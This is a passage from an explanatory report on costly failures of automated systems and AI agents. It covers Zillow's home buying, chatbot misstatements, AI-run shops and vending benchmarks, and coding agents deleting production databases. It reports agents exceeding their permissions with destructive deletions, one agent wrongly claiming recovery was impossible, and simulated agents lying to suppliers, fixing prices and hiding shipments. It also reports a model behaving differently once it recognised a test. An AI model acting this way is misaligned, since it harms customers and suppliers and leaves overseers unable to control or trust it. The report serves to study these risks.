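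Zillow's losses continued after it closed the business. The company expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the last quarter of the year, mostly on houses it had not finished buying, presumably because it had already agreed to buy them. Fortune (2021) reported that Zillow held 9,800 houses. After the company stopped making new decisions, it still had to sell everything it had bought by mistake, as Knight did.

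Zillow lost less on these houses than it had feared, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Group Reports Fourth Quarter & Full Year Results* (2022). The Real Deal (2022) still reported a loss of $880 million on the house-flipping business and an average loss of about $25,000 on each house sold, before interest. Profits elsewhere in the company reduced its net loss for 2021 to $528 million.

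The four cases compare as follows:

| Failure | Source | Duration | Loss | Average loss per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's trading program | SEC | 45 minutes | Over $460 million | About $10 million |
| Accounting agent | Help Net Security | Under an hour | About $50,000 | Over $830 |
| Agent on the DN42 network | InfoQ | About a day | $6,531 before a reduction | About $4.50 |
| Zillow's house purchases | Zillow Group | Three months | $304 million write-down | About $2,300 |

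Zillow lost money more than 4,000 times more slowly than Knight, but overpaying for houses in a single quarter still cost it about two-thirds as much as Knight lost. Zillow had more than seconds to react, but it needed an earlier sign that its forecasts were wrong and managers willing to buy fewer houses when they saw it.

Zillow's managers were responsible for part of the loss because they decided how heavily to rely on the forecasts. Its competitors Opendoor and Offerpad started buying fewer houses during the summer because they were wary of a market that was hard to predict, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Bisnow. Zillow didn't pause its purchases until October. It first blamed a shortage of renovation workers, then announced two weeks later that it was leaving the business, Fortune reported.

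Zillow Group's limited capacity to renovate and resell houses was also a problem. The company said it had pushed some sales into the next quarter. The longer a house waits for renovation, the longer the company is exposed to changes in its price, and a forecast of the price in four months is of little use for predicting the price in six.

### Why a company buys its own mistakes

A company that makes automatic offers can lose money even if its estimates are correct on average, because recipients choose which offers to accept.

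Suppose a company estimates the values of houses that are each worth exactly $400,000 and offers the owners whatever it estimates. The estimates are unbiased and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 4%, or $16,000. The owners know the true value and sell only if the offer is higher.

Half of the offers are too low, and the owners refuse them. The other half are too high, and the owners accept. The company therefore buys only the houses it has overestimated. For a normal distribution, the average error among these houses is

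average overpayment = standard deviation × √(2/π) ≈ $16,000 × 0.80 ≈ $12,800.

If the company tested its model on all $400,000 houses, including those it did not buy, the average error would be zero, but the company would still lose $12,800 per purchase. Economists call this adverse selection, where the other side accepts a deal mainly when the terms are bad for whoever offered it.

Offering less than the estimate helps less than one might expect. If the company subtracts $16,000 from every offer, owners accept only when it has overestimated the house's value by more than this amount. The company still overpays by an average of $8,400 per house, and it buys 16 houses for every 100 offers instead of 50.

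The situation is worse if the forecasts are too high for the whole market, as they might be when price growth slows unexpectedly. The next table adds a shared error of $16,000 to every offer:

| Offers | Share accepted | Average overpayment | Loss per 100 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on average | 50% | $12,800 | $640,000 |
| Reduced by $16,000 | 16% | $8,400 | $133,000 |
| Too high by $16,000 | 84% | $20,600 | $1.73 million |

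The shared error raises both the loss on each house and the number of houses the company buys, so the total loss is almost three times what it would be if the estimates were correct on average. This would look like success to the sales department, because more owners accept the company's offers, the business grows, and the accounts show no loss until the company resells the houses.

Real owners are less well informed than those in the example, and many will take a lower price for a quick and certain sale. If every owner accepted up to $16,000 below the true value, the average overpayment with unbiased offers would fall to about $4,600, which the company could cover with a fee. Zillow's published results do not separate the effect of selection from that of a changing market, so selection may have contributed to its loss, but how much is unclear from those results.

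Selection can also increase the number of wrong decisions in other automated systems, because people respond to the mistake. An insurer whose model underestimates the risk of certain drivers will attract those drivers, because its competitors charge them more. A shop whose refund software is too generous with one kind of claim can expect more claims of that kind once customers find out.

### Promises made to customers

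A system can also cost its owner money by telling a customer something untrue. The best-known case involves a bereavement fare, a reduced price that some airlines offer to people traveling because a relative has died. In November 2022, after a grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about these fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for a partial refund within days. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

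In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that it negligently gave wrong or misleading information, and that relying on this information was reasonable and caused a financial loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

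Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer contained a link to a page with the correct policy. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, or to check one against the other. Linking to official terms beneath an automated answer may therefore not protect a company.

The decision is a limited guide to other disputes. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, so courts elsewhere do not have to follow it. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but did not submit the relevant part, so the decision does not settle whether a clear clause would have changed the result. The airline also gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The chatbot may have used a language model or an incorrectly written script, and Rivers did not need to know which to decide the case.

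The sum was small because only one customer had sued. A chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question, and if a thousand customers had each lost as much as Moffatt, the damages would have been about $650,000. The airline was also slow to learn of the mistake. An employee did not admit that the chatbot had used misleading words until February 8, 2023, 89 days after the conversation and only after Moffatt had sent a screenshot. Until then, other customers could have received the same advice.

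A false statement can also drive customers away. In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, found that signing in on one computer logged them out on another. When a user asked why, Cursor's AI support bot replied that a subscription was valid on only one device. The company had no such policy. The answer spread on Reddit, and several customers said they were canceling. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, then apologized and said the bot had been wrong.

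In the Air Canada case, the false rule was in the customer's favor, so the loss was money the airline had to pay. Cursor's bot invented a restriction, so the company risked losing subscriptions. A legal claim has a precise sum, but a company may never learn how many customers left because of what its bot told them.

### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

Suppose the online shop lets an agent order supplies, and the agent orders 1,000 boxes of packing tape instead of 100, at $30 a box. The supplier delivers all 1,000 and bills the shop $30,000, which is $27,000 more than the shop meant to spend.

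The shop would probably have to pay unless the supplier accepted returns. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under section 14, programs acting for two parties can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did, so a lack of supervision alone is no excuse. The reasoning in Moffatt's case supports this, since the tribunal did not let Air Canada treat its software as a separate party, although that dispute was about information and not a purchase.

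A private customer has somewhat more protection, but it is poorly suited to AI agents. Section 10 of the same act lets individuals undo certain mistakes they make in dealing with another party's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct the mistake and they report it promptly. A shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page might qualify. The rule less clearly helps a shopper whose own agent enters the wrong number, because the mistake then comes from the shopper's side.

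The buyer could try to recover the money from the company that developed the agent. Whether that works depends mainly on their contract, and software suppliers commonly limit what they owe for business losses. The buyer would also have to show that the agent was defective, which is difficult if the instructions were vague or the buyer gave it a payment credential with no spending limit.

In practice, the seller may agree to share the cost. The operator of the agent on the DN42 network had given it full access to the AWS account, and AWS charged the operator for everything the agent rented. After negotiations, AWS reduced the bill from $6,531 to $1,894, according to InfoQ. A cloud provider can afford this more easily than a supplier who has already shipped 1,000 boxes of tape.

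## How well do AI agents run a business when left alone?

Since 2025, several AI agents have run businesses that buy and sell real goods. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, set up most of these businesses to find out what would go wrong. One agent made money in a friendly office, another went bankrupt in a newsroom, and a third was losing money in a rented San Francisco shop in September 2026. In simulations, the best agents turn $500 into more than $15,000 in a year.

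### An office shop

Project Vend, a joint experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, began in the spring of 2025 with a small refrigerator, some baskets and a payment iPad in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent called Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its instructions in *Project Vend*. It was to make a profit on goods from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The customers were Anthropic employees, who could ask for any product, haggle over prices and try to trick the agent, and they did so from the start.

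The first phase lasted a month, according to the technology news site Futurism, and the shop lost money. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), better tools, and extra machines in San Francisco, New York and London. A second agent acted as chief executive and a third designed T-shirts and other merchandise. As this phase went on, weeks with a loss mostly disappeared.

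The agent wasn't entirely alone in either phase. Andon Labs stocked the shelves and, in the first phase, secretly acted as the wholesaler. In the second, Anthropic gave the agent no way to pay suppliers, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. It set prices, offered discounts and promised deliveries without that check, and these decisions caused much of the trouble. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar division of work at seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents made all the business decisions, and Andon Labs' staff helped with orders and restocking for a fee.

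### A newsroom and a rented shop

Anthropic then gave the system to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who tried the setups from both phases. A shop agent with $1,000 worked alongside a chief executive agent, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The shop agent ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live betta fish. The payments news site PYMNTS reported in *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) that journalists talked the agent into giving away the console, a fish and all its other stock, and that the business went bankrupt.

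A similar setup had been making money at Anthropic, partly because employees there had begun to tire of pressing the agent for bargains. The reporters, by contrast, were looking for ways to get things free.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real shop, Andon Market, managed by an AI agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and two employees to manage, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made nearly all the decisions about products, decoration and hiring, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). The founders signed the lease and helped with permits. Andon Labs formally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and intervenes when necessary.

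The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time Bloomberg reported on it that spring, according to a Ukrainian summary of the article. Luna calculated that the shop needed to make about $500 a day to break even, but rent alone is about $250 a day. If Luna meant sales, the remaining $250 would have to cover goods and wages, which seems optimistic. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGate article that described a shop with no customers, nothing useful on sale and fast-growing losses. The founders had never expected it to be lucrative, and boutiques run by people also fail, so the loss alone does not prove that a human manager would have done better.

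Andon Labs also gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported strong trade after two weeks, though curiosity may have brought in many of those early customers.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent their own businesses and compete to make the most real profit. Eight of the businesses it lists, including Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow, had made 11 sales between them and lost a total of $1,142. None of the eight had made a profit yet, though new businesses often lose money at first.

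### A simulated year

Unlike a real shop, which runs once, a simulation lets researchers give many models the same task several times. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) introduced a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which has since replaced the test with a harder version.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 to run a simulated vending machine business for one year. The agent searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It pays a fee of $2 a day, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five or six runs.

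| Model | Period | Average final balance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 (history) | Just under $5,500 | Futurism |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 | Andon Labs |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 | Andon Labs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 | Andon Labs |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 | Andon Labs |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 | Andon Labs |
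| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 | Andon Labs |

The best score in September 2026 was almost three times that of Gemini 3 Pro, but newer models do not always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged only $5,422. Higher model fees do not reliably bring higher earnings either. A run with GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in fees and earns only slightly more than a run with GPT-6 Sol, which costs $104.

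Even the best agents fail to earn most of the available money. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year. GPT-6 Astra's balance is about a quarter of that. The $63,000 is a calculation, and an actual person might not reach it.

### Which errors have become rarer?

Selling below cost was the most damaging mistake in Project Vend's first phase, and it seems to have been the easiest to correct. Tungsten cubes were popular in the office, and the agent, Claudius, quoted prices for them without checking their cost. Its largest loss came from buying a large number of metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sell for $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

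In the second phase, the inventory system always showed the agent what it had paid for each item. New instructions also required it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic, and Anthropic considers this research step one of its most effective changes. It is unclear how much each change contributed, because the company also upgraded the model and the tools, and customers were losing interest in haggling.

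Persuasion was a harder problem. In the first phase, the agent handed out discount codes and gave away a tungsten cube. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The chief executive agent was supposed to be stricter. After it started, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit cost the shop the full price of a sale. The executive also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It used the same model as the shop agent, so it shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them behave in business like a friend who wants to be nice.

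Employees could also talk the agents into commitments more serious than a discount. One employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were willing until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported thefts from the refrigerator, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an employee's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a man named Mihir was the new chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to reverse this.

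Agents also invent facts. For a time, Claudius told customers to send their payments to an account that did not exist. On March 31, 2025, it described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah, and later said it had signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not fully explain the episode or how the agent recovered from it.

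A year later, Luna told callers that it had ordered tea from a particular vendor, although Andon Market does not sell tea, according to Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026). Agents also make ordinary bookkeeping mistakes. In one message, Project Vend's chief executive agent reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a $15,000 target and gave the gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too small. Newer models still make mistakes with money, such as recommending duplicate payments in tests by Koc and colleagues.

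AI agents have improved most clearly at staying on task over long runs. Backlund and Petersson found in early 2025 that models which handled short tasks well often lost coherence over a long simulation, and that results varied greatly. In Project Vend, the shop agent and its executive sometimes chatted all night and drifted into messages about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic wrote firmer instructions. The top models on Vending-Bench 2 now use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, with no sign of getting worse. They can still make the compounding errors described earlier, because using tools consistently doesn't stop a model from building on a mistake. Running a real shop also involves more duties than running a vending machine. Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, had to find an employee at the last minute, and repeatedly ordered too many candles.

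### Profit by deception

Claudius gave too much away, but some of the newest agents in simulations cheat. They are told that only their year-end bank balance counts. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) documents how they raise it. The company counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

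In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 lowered the prices it had actually paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. In another, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds and recorded in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

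Some agents also fix prices when they compete. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. These repeated games are closer to a controlled experiment on pricing than any of the real shops, because researchers can change the model and keep the market the same.

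An agent can score highly without cheating. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. A company therefore can't infer an agent's conduct from its profits, whether high or low.

In a real business, some of this simulated profit would become a liability. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, a customer who is refused a refund can dispute the card payment, and a supplier who discovers a lie may stop delivering. The benchmark's final balance does not account for fines or lawsuits. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* rightly cautions that a simulation does not prove the model would act this way in a live system. The simulation still gives companies a reason to check how an agent treats suppliers and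 customers before telling it to maximize profit.

### From a simulated profit to a real one

The simulated machine is much easier to run than Andon Market. Its location fee is $730 a year, while Andon Market's rent is $90,000. Simulated customers buy based on price, season, weather and day of the week, so an agent that stocks ordinary drinks and snacks at sensible prices will sell something. Luna had to guess what people in one San Francisco neighborhood would buy, and few of them seem to have wanted its candles.

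Some models also recognize that they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the paper behind the benchmark, including how it models demand, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, the model suspected that the researchers had arranged it, and it was partly right. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th. In a real shop, the model might trade more boldly, or it might mistake a real complaint for a test and ignore it.

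The benchmark also does not measure how well people could supervise the agent, because the agent is instructed to expect no help. Wang and colleagues similarly criticize agent safety tests for fixing the user's role, which means the tests cannot show when someone could have stopped the agent or undone its actions.

The real shops have different limitations. They handled small sums, each was a single trial, and no human manager ran a matching shop for comparison. Anthropic's employees and the reporters also tried much harder to trick the agent than most snack shop customers would. However, a company that lets an agent approve large refunds or sign contracts should expect attempts at least as determined, because people would have more to gain from tricking it.

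Average scores can also mislead anyone choosing a model, because they can hide failed runs. Suppose an agent finishes four simulated years with $14,000 each and a fifth with $100. Its average is $11,220, almost the same as Claude Opus 5's score, although one of the five businesses collapsed. A company that opens one shop would get only one of these results, not the average. The geometric mean, which multiplies the five results and takes the fifth root, is only about $5,200 because a single very bad run lowers it sharply. Andon Labs' leaderboard offers both kinds of average.

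The leaderboard also gives a margin for each score, which for Claude Opus 5 is plus or minus $2,094. If this is the standard deviation, a typical run landed within a few thousand dollars of the average. If it is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average, single runs varied more than twice as much. Opus 5 beat the older Opus 4.7 by only $245, which is too small a gap on either reading to tell which of them would run the better shop.

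## How do AI agents destroy data or stop services when nobody attacks them?

An AI agent that runs a shop usually loses money gradually, but one that works on a company's computers can delete a customer database with a single command. In four widely reported cases between July 2025 and April 2026, data disappeared or a service failed during ordinary technical work with an AI tool, with no attacker involved.

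Software companies usually keep at least two versions of a system. Customers use the production environment, while engineers try out changes in a development or staging environment, where a mistake should only delay their work. In the Replit and PocketOS cases, an agent doing development work destroyed production data.

### Replit: a deletion during a freeze

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, tested it and posted about the results on X. On about the ninth day, he reported that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on roughly 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

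Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to ask before doing anything. The freeze was only an instruction, and Lemkin later complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and called this unacceptable. The events just before the deletion are less certain, because the account of them comes from the agent's own replies, which Lemkin published as screenshots. The agent claimed it had seen empty database results, panicked and run a command without permission.

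The agent also told Lemkin that rolling back the database would not restore the data, but he tried it and it worked. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production databases, and Masad promised a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything.

### PocketOS: nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of the company's database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). Railway, which hosted the database, gave its version in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

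The agent came from the code editor Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was doing a routine task in staging when it found that a credential did not match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers.

To do that, the agent needed a token that Railway would accept, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete storage. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send Railway commands. Railway then deleted the volume, which contained the production database, without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

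Crane and Abdelwahab print the same deletion command, so the action is well documented, but they disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted and that nothing warned him how powerful this one was. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a single workspace or project, but concedes that the company's setup process did not make the right choice obvious.

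Both have a point. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes mainly limit where a program can act, while Crane wanted to limit what it could do there. A token restricted to staging should have protected the production volume, but one for managing domains in production might still have allowed the deletion.

Railway also gave people who deleted a volume in the dashboard, the website that people use, 48 hours to change their mind, but it immediately deleted volumes when a program made the request through the API. A Railway reply in the support thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* shows that the dashboard already had this grace period before the incident. Railway has since added it to the API.

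### When did it happen, and how much data came back?

The deletion took place on Friday, April 24, 2026. Crane refers to a Friday afternoon and says rental customers arrived on Saturday morning to find that the businesses had no record of them. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported failures, also gives April 24. Leib (2026) implies in the ABC News article *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that it happened on Saturday, the day Crane published his post.

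Reports of how much data PocketOS lost differ because the situation changed over the weekend. At first, the newest backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

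On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still mentions "significant data loss" but not the recovery. PocketOS therefore seems to have been without three months of records for about two days, with little or no permanent loss. That conclusion relies on Crane and Railway, but Crane had publicly attacked Railway the day before and had little reason to exaggerate the recovery.

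Crane could no longer see any recent backups, and he quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. According to Abdelwahab, the API command made the backups look unavailable to the customer, but Railway could still restore the data.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. The restoration came about two days after the deletion. Crane says he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, so it was detected quickly, but the damage lasted because nobody quickly found a usable backup.

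### AWS Cost Explorer: a disputed deletion

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to analyze their cloud spending, stopped working in one region in mainland China. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives the approximate date as December 15.

The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* made the outage public in February 2026. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that it lasted 13 hours, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

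Amazon replied the next day that the cause was a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that allowed more than it should have. It called the interruption brief, without giving a duration, and said it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon said AI was not the cause but did not directly address whether Kiro had deleted anything. It had already told the Financial Times that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved".

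The two accounts overlap considerably. Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, which fits what the employees described. Amazon also said that Kiro by default asks for authorization before acting, but neither account establishes whether the engineer had switched this off or had approved the deletion. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention", but did not say what the issue was.

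The Financial Times also reported a second outage, which three employees linked to Amazon Q Developer, an older assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial does not show that it never happened.

### Amazon's shop: bad advice from an old document

Amazon's retail website went down for about six hours on March 5, 2026, and customers could not check out or see prices. Amazon attributed the outage to an erroneous software deployment. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that it was one of four high-severity incidents in a week.

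The following week, the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described an internal briefing note that mentioned a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. The note also named new uses of generative AI that lacked fully established safeguards as a contributing factor.

Amazon then published a correction saying that only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools, although the newspaper reported that the briefing note required senior sign-off for some of these engineers.

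Amazon's correction and the briefing note may both be accurate because they cover different periods. The correction concerns one week of outages, while the note, according to Roytburg, described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. She also cites a Financial Times report that someone removed the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. That could mean Amazon had found the reference to be wrong, or just embarrassing.

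According to press reports, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders on March 5. Amazon did not identify which incident involved the AI tool, and the briefing note did not specify which incidents the meeting would cover. The evidence therefore does not support blaming AI for the lost orders.

### From an obstacle to a deletion

The Replit, PocketOS and Cost Explorer cases have much in common, although the evidence is weaker for some details than for others:

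| Stage | Replit | PocketOS | AWS Cost Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Empty database results, by the agent's account | A credential that did not match | An unspecified issue |
| Improvised fix | A database command | Deleting a volume | Deleting and recreating the environment, by the Financial Times' account |
| Excess access | Development work could reach production data | A token that covered the whole account | A role with more permissions than intended |
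| Missing confirmation | Nothing enforced the freeze | The API deleted at once | No second person's approval |
| Backups | Rollback worked | Volume backups disappeared from view, but Railway restored the data | No reported data loss |

In each case, the agent tried to remove a small problem that an engineer might have reported or investigated instead. Deleting something and rebuilding it is a common repair in software development, and often the quickest one in a test environment. In production, the same repair destroys whatever the environment contains, such as customers' bookings.

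The excess access often exists long before the failure. A coding agent commonly runs on a developer's computer and can read many of the files the developer can, so it can use any token saved in them, whatever the token's original purpose. PocketOS's token presumably had permission to delete the production volume from the day the company created the token, but that permission did no harm while people used the token only for domains.

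The coding tool could have stopped the deletion by asking the developer to confirm it, the hosting company by asking its customer, or the employer by requiring a second engineer to agree. Crane points out that Cursor's documentation describes guardrails against destructive actions, and says his project had its own safety rules. Neither stopped the request, and Railway's API accepted it because the token was valid. Abdelwahab explains that the API treated the agent like any automated deployment program, since such programs send similar commands for legitimate reasons.

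Live monitoring would have been little help to PocketOS, because nine seconds is barely enough time to read the command and realize what it does. In another alleged case, 48,000 files were lost in 103 seconds, according to the headline of TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

Deleted data can be recovered only if a copy survives, so a backup that the same command can delete gives little protection. The command that deleted PocketOS's database could also reach its visible backups, and the company recovered because Railway could still restore the data. Lemkin was able to roll his database back because the agent's command had not destroyed the earlier state.

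In the incident at Amazon's shop, the AI tool only gave advice and a person acted on it, according to Amazon. There is no sign that the tool had excessive access or deleted anything. The incident still resembles the others in that Amazon's systems, by its own account, let a single mistake have a wider effect than it should have.

### User error or AI error?

Amazon says the Cost Explorer incident could also have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. This is plausible. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a Railway customer describes a very similar accident on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS lost its database. Two volumes were in conflict and the database would not start, so the customer deleted one with the same API command used at PocketOS. The customer took the blame for deleting the wrong volume, which contained the production data. As at PocketOS, there was an obstacle,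 a quick repair and no chance to undo it.

Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the Cost Explorer mistake, but objects that a person didn't. The objection is fair, but the permissions still matter. If the Financial Times' account is right, the outage happened because Kiro tried to delete the environment and had a role that allowed it. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, while the broad role would have remained an unnoticed weakness if Kiro had acted more cautiously. "User error" and "AI error" therefore each describe only one of two necessary causes.

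The companies also benefit from the labels they use. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the permissions. Railway's chief executive called the PocketOS agent a "rogue customer AI", which draws attention to the customer and the model. Crane, who had already contacted lawyers, blamed Cursor and Railway more than his own company, which had left a powerful token in a file.

Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test this, it would need to compare the number of destructive mistakes per thousand changes made by agents with the number made by engineers who had similar permissions and did similar work. Amazon's public statements don't include this comparison.

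Even if AI agents make errors at the same rate as engineers, they can increase the number of accidents by making more changes. Suppose a company's engineers make 1,000 changes a day, and one change in 100,000 destroys something important. The company can expect an accident about every 100 days. If agents raise the number of changes to 5,000 a day at the same error rate, it can expect one about every 20 days, or five times as many.

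An agent may also be less careful than the person whose permissions it uses. Abdelwahab argues that a human engineer knows production and staging mean different things even when the API treats them alike, and that a person who makes a mistake tends to stop and ask for help. People aren't always this careful, as the accident on April 13 shows. Still, an employer that gives an engineer broad access relies partly on the engineer's judgment about when to use it. An employer that gives an agent the same access loses some of that protection, even though no setting has changed.

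Amazon responded to the Cost Explorer outage by requiring peer review for production access, which can stop a bad change whether an agent or an engineer proposed it. Railway's 48-hour delay likewise protects customers from both their own mistakes and their agents'.

"User error" is a less convincing description of the incident at Amazon's shop, because the engineer followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool. Amazon acknowledges this but writes that the cause was "unrelated to AI". The engineer should perhaps have checked the advice, and someone should have updated the wiki it came from. But the tool was also one of the causes, because it based a wrong recommendation on an old document, even though it wrote no code. Last Week in AWS, a publication about Amazon's cloud business, mocks the company for using the distinction between giving advice and writing code as a defense.

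### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it had been given. Crane presents this reply as an admission "on the record, in writing", but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to treat details from the chatbot with caution.

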